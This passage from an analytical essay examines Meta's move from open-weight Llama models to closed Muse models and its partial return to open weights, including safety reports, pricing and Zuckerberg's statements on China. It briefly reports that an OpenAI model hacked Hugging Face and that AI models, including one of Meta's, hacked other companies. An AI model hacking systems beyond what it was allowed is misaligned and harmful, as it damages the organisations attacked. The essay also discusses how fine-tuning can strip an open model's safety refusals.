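Both sides had something to gain. Wynn-Williams was selling a book, which sold 60,000 copies in its first week (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta whistleblower claims tech giant built $18 billion business by aiding China*). Meta had obtained an arbitrator's order barring her from promoting it, and she testified that she risked $50,000 in damages for each disparaging remark.

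The next day Senator Hawley's office (2025) published a letter asking Zuckerberg to testify at a second hearing. Blumenthal said he and the Republican senator Ron Johnson had opened their own investigation and demanded Meta's records on China. Those records could show what Facebook's engineers told Chinese officials about AI, but they would be little help in checking the claim about DeepSeek, which depends on how DeepSeek trained its models.

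## Meta's closed models and its partial return to open weights

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, five months after the reports about ChatBIT, and again let outsiders download the weights. A year later its best model was a closed one. By October 2026 it was selling its strongest models and giving away the weights of a weaker one. Zuckerberg's written statements about China also changed over this period.

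### Llama 4 and the Superintelligence Labs

Critics panned Llama 4 as a dud, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). Meta also admitted that it had raised its published benchmark scores by using unreleased versions fine-tuned for particular tasks. The general version did worse. Such a gap is hard to hide with an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and repeat the tests.

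Zuckerberg responded by setting up a unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, whom he had hired in the Scale AI deal. The two men recruited researchers from rival companies with pay packages that reportedly ran into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a short manifesto on "personal superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that helps individuals pursue their own goals. He wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. According to Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, one danger he mentioned was that AI could become a force for replacing large parts of society, though that danger has little to do with whether outsiders can download a model.

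Zuckerberg had already expressed some caution in 2024, when, as Nolan noted, he said on a podcast that releasing a model might be unsafe if AI's capabilities changed significantly. At the time, Meta was still giving away its best models and had almost no income from selling access, which is a reason to think he meant it.

A JPMorgan analyst asked about the subject on Meta's earnings call later the same day. According to Meta's transcript (2025), Zuckerberg replied that the company's thinking hadn't particularly changed, since it had always released some models and kept others. He gave three reasons for holding models back: some had become too big for most outsiders to use, releasing those might be "primarily helping competitors", and safety would matter more as superintelligence approached.

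The first two reasons fit badly with what he said and did at other times. In the July 2024 letter, he said he expected releasing Llama to give competitors little advantage. Less than 15 months after the call, Meta released a model with twice as many parameters as its largest open Llama.

Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that by December 2025 Meta was preparing a model, codenamed Avocado, that it might keep closed and sell access to. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* added that support for open release had faded inside the company after Llama 4's poor results.

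Bloomberg also reported that Meta was using outside models to train Avocado, including Alibaba's Qwen (Sun, 2025, *Meta Said to Shift to Profit-Driven AI Model Development Using Alibaba's Qwen*). If Avocado became Muse Spark, as the dates suggest, Meta trained its first big closed model with help from a Chinese open-weight one. Two years earlier, Alibaba had borrowed from Llama's architecture to build Qwen.

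### Muse Spark and its safeguards

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. People could use it in the Meta AI app and on Meta's website, but only selected partners could try the API. Kahn pointed out that this made the model even more proprietary than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which any customer could pay to use.

Muse Spark was good but not the best. Meta reported that it scored 89.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, compared with 92.7 to 94.3 percent for the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Zuckerberg promised on launch day that the Muse family would also include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

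Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published later that month, contains the strongest evidence that Meta had a safety reason to keep Muse Spark closed. Before adding safeguards, Meta rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help somebody make or use one. Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to detect users who kept trying. With these safeguards, it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

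Both kinds of safeguard depend on Meta keeping the weights private, because anyone who has them can run the model without Meta's monitoring and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. Meta did not test what would happen if somebody fine-tuned Muse Spark for harmful purposes, explaining that it assumed users would not have the weights.

However, Meta also published figures that make releasing Muse Spark look less dangerous. It compared the model with three unnamed open-weight models on tests of the difficult steps in carrying out a real attack.

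| Test | Muse Spark | Best of the three open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 |

Muse Spark was clearly ahead only on chemical threats. For the other tasks, anyone could already download a model that was about as good. By the marginal-risk test that defenders of open weights prefer, releasing Muse Spark would therefore have added less danger than the "high risk" rating suggests.

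### Selling the best model and releasing one below it

Meta released new models quickly after that, and it kept most of them closed.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights | How outsiders get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed | Meta's apps, API for selected partners |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | Paid API |
| Early August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed | Paid API |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open | Download |
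| Before 12 October | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | Meta's own services |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed | Paid API and Muse Code |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder Full | Closed | Muse Code subscription |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open | Download, or API from other companies |

Meta first sold API access to its own models with Muse Spark 1.1. It initially undercut its rivals on price, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It also offered an image model, Muse Image, at a list price of only one cent per image.

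Meta charged more once it had better models. *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Muse Wonder is among the most expensive models tracked by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged that the Wonder models were behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on the usual benchmarks and about level with the best from OpenAI and Google at that time. Meta offered Wonder Full, the stronger of the two, only to subscribers to Muse Code, its tool for programmers.

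Meta would not say whether it would ever release the weights of a Wonder model. Wang pointed to Muse Glimmer and said, "we're still committed to open source" (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*).

Three days after the Wonder launch, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. On 10 August it had promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026). Releasing them that day would have meant giving away its best model, as it used to do with Llama. By the time Meta kept the promise, it had launched Spark 1.3 and both Wonder models.

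Meta released the open version about ten weeks after the closed one. It announced Muse Spark 1.2 together with Muse Code, which launched in August, and the model was on sale by 10 August. Muse Spark 1.2 therefore came out between 1 and 10 August, 66 to 75 days before Muse Spark Open. Counting from the first Muse Spark gives 190 days, but that overstates the delay because the open model is a later and better version.

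One pair of models is not enough to show a policy. It isn't publicly known whether Meta deliberately waited until it had Wonder to sell. Meta also gave the open version extra safety training, which must have accounted for some of the delay. Lambert thought that Muse Spark Open was probably Spark 1.2 with this training added, and that the training had lowered its score on Artificial Analysis's index by only one point.

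Meta's releases fit the ledger's prediction that a company selling access will keep its best model closed and give away weaker ones. The open model could still take customers from Meta's cheaper Spark models, because other companies, including Together AI and Groq, offered it through their own APIs from the first day. The licence limits that loss by requiring the larger hosts to make a separate agreement with Meta. (Riley gave the revenue threshold as $20 million over 12 months, while Lambert gave it as $20 million a month.)

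The safety checks on the open version are harder to judge. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises to update its risk report promptly when a closed model becomes open. On the day it released Muse Spark Open, Meta said that the model met its thresholds and that a full evaluation report would be available soon. Releasing the model before the report matters because Meta can't recall the weights if a later test reveals a problem. Meta also didn't say in its announcement whether the tests covered malicious fine-tuning, which it had left out in April.

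### Behind the Chinese models

Meta advertised Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model. This was true in October 2026, but its American competitors were weak. Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that would have been better than the best Western one without the new models that Meta and the start-up Reflection released that week. He thought the two releases had roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open-weight models.

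The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reported Meta's claim that the model matched leading Chinese systems and sometimes beat them. Lambert rated it lower, placing it above Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and near DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, but behind GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so by Lambert's ranking Meta's model was weaker than a Chinese one that was already three months old.

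That ranking greatly reduces what the PLA could gain from Meta's return to open weights. When Meta released the largest Llama 3.1 in 2024, it claimed that no other downloadable model was as good. In October 2026 a Chinese military laboratory could already have downloaded a stronger model from a Chinese company, with documentation in Chinese and no American licence. A team that wanted the most capable free model therefore had no reason to choose Muse Spark Open, though it might still suit some special purpose. Its size is not much of an obstacle, since Meta showed it running on two Apple desktop computers.

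The release ranks below the Chinese models but can still win Meta customers who would rather not use a Chinese one. Lambert has repeatedly found that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and quality, even though the Chinese models are usually released earlier.

### What Zuckerberg wrote about China in 2024 and 2026

Zuckerberg explained the return to open weights in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he published on Meta's website alongside Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026. The essay is mostly about superintelligence and who should control it. He argued that the greatest danger is one company, government or AI system having far more power than everyone else, and that the remedy is to spread the technology widely. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said this concentration of power worried him more than any of the specific risks others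 talk about.

The part about American leadership covers some of the same ground as the theft argument of July 2024, but its claims are quite different.

| Subject | Letter of July 2024 | Essay of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | China will steal closed models | Not mentioned |
| Keeping technology from China | Closing models "will not work" | Export controls on chips have worked and should continue |
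| Value of being ahead | Hopes for a lasting advantage from moving first | Even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable" |
| Learning from other companies' models | Wants developers to be free to use Llama for this | The law should protect distillation |
| Foreign open-weight models | Not discussed | The United States should not restrict them |

The sharpest conflict is over how much time matters. Closing a model that is useful for six months kept it from China for about two months or more in all but one of the earlier cases. If two months are incredibly valuable, a developer shouldn't dismiss such delays.

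Zuckerberg also warned that a policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. This seems hard to reconcile with the argument that delaying China by a month would matter little. Meta itself kept Muse Spark 1.2 closed for a little over two months.

His views can partly be reconciled. The two-month advantage he described was two months of having the best product, which matters because people always want to use the most advanced model. A spy agency that steals a copy doesn't take any of the developer's customers. On this reading, which is compatible with the 2024 letter, the United States stays ahead by building the next model quickly, and keeping the last one secret helps little.

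Export controls on chips also fit the theft argument better than they seem to, because a spy can copy a file but not a hundred thousand processors. If China is going to get the models anyway, it makes sense to control the machines that train and run them. Zuckerberg's essay reasoned similarly about biology, saying he expected physical materials to be easier to control than the spread of knowledge, but it did not extend this reasoning to stolen weights.

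Meta's conduct is harder to reconcile with the claim that secrecy is futile. In its Muse Spark safety report, Meta said it protects weights from theft by keeping a central inventory of them, scoring each version's sensitivity and applying stricter controls to higher scores, limiting who can read them, and monitoring for unauthorized access. A company might take these precautions against criminals, most of whom have far fewer resources than China, while still expecting China to steal the weights. But in 2024 Zuckerberg had written as if companies' poor security were a fact to accept, and by 2026 Meta was trying to improve its own.

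The essay shares a weakness with the letter. Zuckerberg again argued that defenders will be safe with widely available models because they will have more computing power than attackers. But a few pages later he warned that China can build power plants and other infrastructure faster than the United States. If he is right, the United States cannot count on having more computing power than China.

### Distillation and foreign models

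Zuckerberg disagreed with Meta's American rivals about distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) noted, and the Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that did it. Zuckerberg wrote that it was important to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

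He presented this as a way to help American developers, who he thought faced more restrictions on training data than foreign ones. But the principle would also cover Chinese developers. In September, about a month after the essay, American security agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Allowing distillation would work against chip controls, which are meant to slow those firms, because distillation helps them recover some of the progress they lose.

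Meta had less to lose from distillation than its rivals. The agencies named none of Meta's models in their accusation. If Bloomberg was right about Avocado, Meta had also recently used other companies' models for its own training. Meta's interest could change now that it sells a frontier model others may want to copy.

The same principle could help Meta in the authors' lawsuit over Llama's training data, because a general right to learn from anything observable might cover books as well as chatbots' answers. Zuckerberg did not mention the case.

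Meta hasn't applied the principle consistently to its own models. Llama 2's licence banned using the model's output to improve other language models, though Meta later dropped that clause. Lambert found that the conditions in the Muse Spark Open licence extend to the model's outputs, which leaves it unclear whether developers can safely train models on them.

Zuckerberg's case against restricting foreign open models has better support. He mentioned that the website Hugging Face had used open models to deal with a recent security incident, but he did not mention that the model was Chinese. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, which turned to a Chinese open-weight model for its defence because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. An American ban on Chinese models would have prevented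 Hugging Face, an American company, from using that model.

This is only one incident, and a closed developer could solve the problem by giving trusted defenders fuller access. It also does not show that a foreign model is free of hidden flaws. But in this case open weights helped the defender, and the closed models' safeguards hindered the work.

### Critics and allies

*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) includes some of the first reactions to the essay. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable, and called for governments to pause advanced AI development.

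Aguirre objects to building superintelligence at all, so his objection applies to closed models too, but it is more serious for open ones. A company can switch off a closed model if it finds that the model behaves dangerously, but Meta could not do that with Muse Spark Open. Zuckerberg answered that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check. He gave examples, such as a world in which everyone has an excellent lawyer, but no evidence that this would work when attacking is easier than defending.

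Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg about open models while calling him "annoyingly out of touch on his best day". Lane thought people would need shared access to such models to protect voting systems and other public services from AI-assisted hacking. But he said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI designed by Meta, even if that AI was fully open. He wanted as much competition as possible instead.

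Lane's distinction is useful because Zuckerberg tended to treat wide distribution and open weights as the same thing. Meta can offer Wonder to billions of people and still decide its price, which requests it refuses and when to withdraw it. Releasing the weights gives up some of that control, and Meta has done this only with its weaker models.

Zuckerberg offered one check on Meta's own power, writing that its independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. For Muse Spark in April, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk had made the main decisions. Board oversight is an improvement, but Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes that elect the board.

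Lambert welcomed Muse Spark Open but criticized its licence. He considered a complicated and unusual licence an unnecessary risk for a company that wants developers to come back. He also expected many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

### Safety, revenue or Chinese competition

Meta's move to closed models and its partial return to open weights have three plausible explanations. Each makes different predictions about when Meta would change its policy, what it would charge and what reasons it would give.

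| Explanation | Timing | Pricing | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Meta closes models when tests find new dangers | Has no bearing on what Meta releases | Misuse and loss of control |
| Revenue | Meta closes models when it prepares to sell access | Best models cost most, weaker ones are free | Competitors, costs and returns on investment |
| Chinese competition | Meta releases models when Chinese ones pull ahead | Free or cheap enough to win developers | American leadership |

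Safety partly explains Meta's decisions. Zuckerberg cited it as a reason in July 2025 and had allowed for it the year before. Meta then found that Muse Spark could be dangerous without safeguards, and it gave the open model extra training. But Bloomberg reported that in December 2025, four months before Muse Spark launched, Meta was already planning a closed model that it could sell. And in October 2026, Meta released the weights of a more advanced model from the same family. If it had kept the first Muse Spark closed because of the danger of fine-tuning, it needed to explain why that danger no longer ruled out a release, and its announcement did not. It could have argued that equally capable Chinese models were already free, but that is a different reason from the one it gave.

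The revenue explanation fits the order of events better. Meta opened its paid API in July 2026, priced its weaker models low and its best one high, and kept for itself the models that people were most likely to pay for. It also needed the money. On 29 July it reported that its cash flow had fallen by 91 percent (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%*). It expected to spend as much as $145 billion on AI in 2026, equal to 72 percent of its 2025 revenue.

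On the earnings call that day, Zuckerberg said other companies were offering Meta a premium for its spare computing capacity. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents* reported that he preferred to build AI services on that capacity because the profit margins were higher. Two years earlier he had written that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business model.

The revenue explanation does not fit the early dates well. On the day in July 2025 that Zuckerberg made his "careful" statement, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that generative AI would not contribute much revenue that year or the next. Meta also kept Muse Spark closed for about three months before it had a public API. Meta may have been protecting future sales, but it gave up the benefits of open release well before it earned any income from keeping its models closed.

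Chinese competition is a better explanation than revenue for why Meta released Muse Spark Open at all. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Zuckerberg published his essay 25 days later, arguing that America and its allies should lead in open models, which would "make up a large percent of global AI use". Nolan added that Meta probably hoped its openness would set it apart from OpenAI and Anthropic and give it a political argument for government support.

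Kimi K3 can't have been the original cause of Meta's partial return to open weights, since Zuckerberg had already promised new open models in April. Chinese competition also can't explain why Meta closed its models. DeepSeek had already embarrassed American developers in January 2025, and if Meta's priority had been to keep Chinese models from becoming the standard, it would have released the weights of the first Muse Spark as soon as the model was ready.

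Zuckerberg gave a simpler explanation for the gap, writing that Meta would resume releasing open models "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". For a year after Llama 4, the company did have little worth releasing while the new unit rebuilt its methods from scratch. But this doesn't explain why Meta chose not to openly release the competitive model it had by April 2026.

Revenue therefore best explains which models Meta keeps closed, and Chinese competition best explains why it gives any away. Safety probably affected how long the open version took and what training it received. The three motives could also have worked together, and a case in which they conflict would be the decisive test. If Meta released a Wonder model while customers were still paying high prices for it, revenue could not be the main motive. If Meta kept an old, unprofitable model closed because of its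 test results, that would be good evidence that safety was a motive.

### No sign that theft or the PLA changed the policy

Nothing public suggests that fear of theft or the PLA's use of Llama played any part in these decisions. Zuckerberg mentioned neither when he explained his caution to investors in July 2025. In the August 2026 essay, he named China only as a competitor in building infrastructure and discussed foreign laboratories as commercial rivals.

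The timing also suggests that the ChatBIT reports of November 2024 did not prompt Meta's move to closed models. If the reports had alarmed Meta's leaders, the natural time to stop releasing open weights was before Llama 4, but Meta released that model with open weights the following April. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer under a licence with no ban on military use. It restored the ban for Muse Spark Open, but it had used similar wording since 2023, long before anyone reported on ChatBIT.

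Meta's executives may have discussed the PLA in private, and a company has little reason to say publicly that a foreign army's use of its product made it change course. Still, when Meta closed its models, it could have said it was keeping them from China, which would have pleased its critics in Congress. Zuckerberg would then have had to explain why he no longer believed that secrecy wouldn't work.
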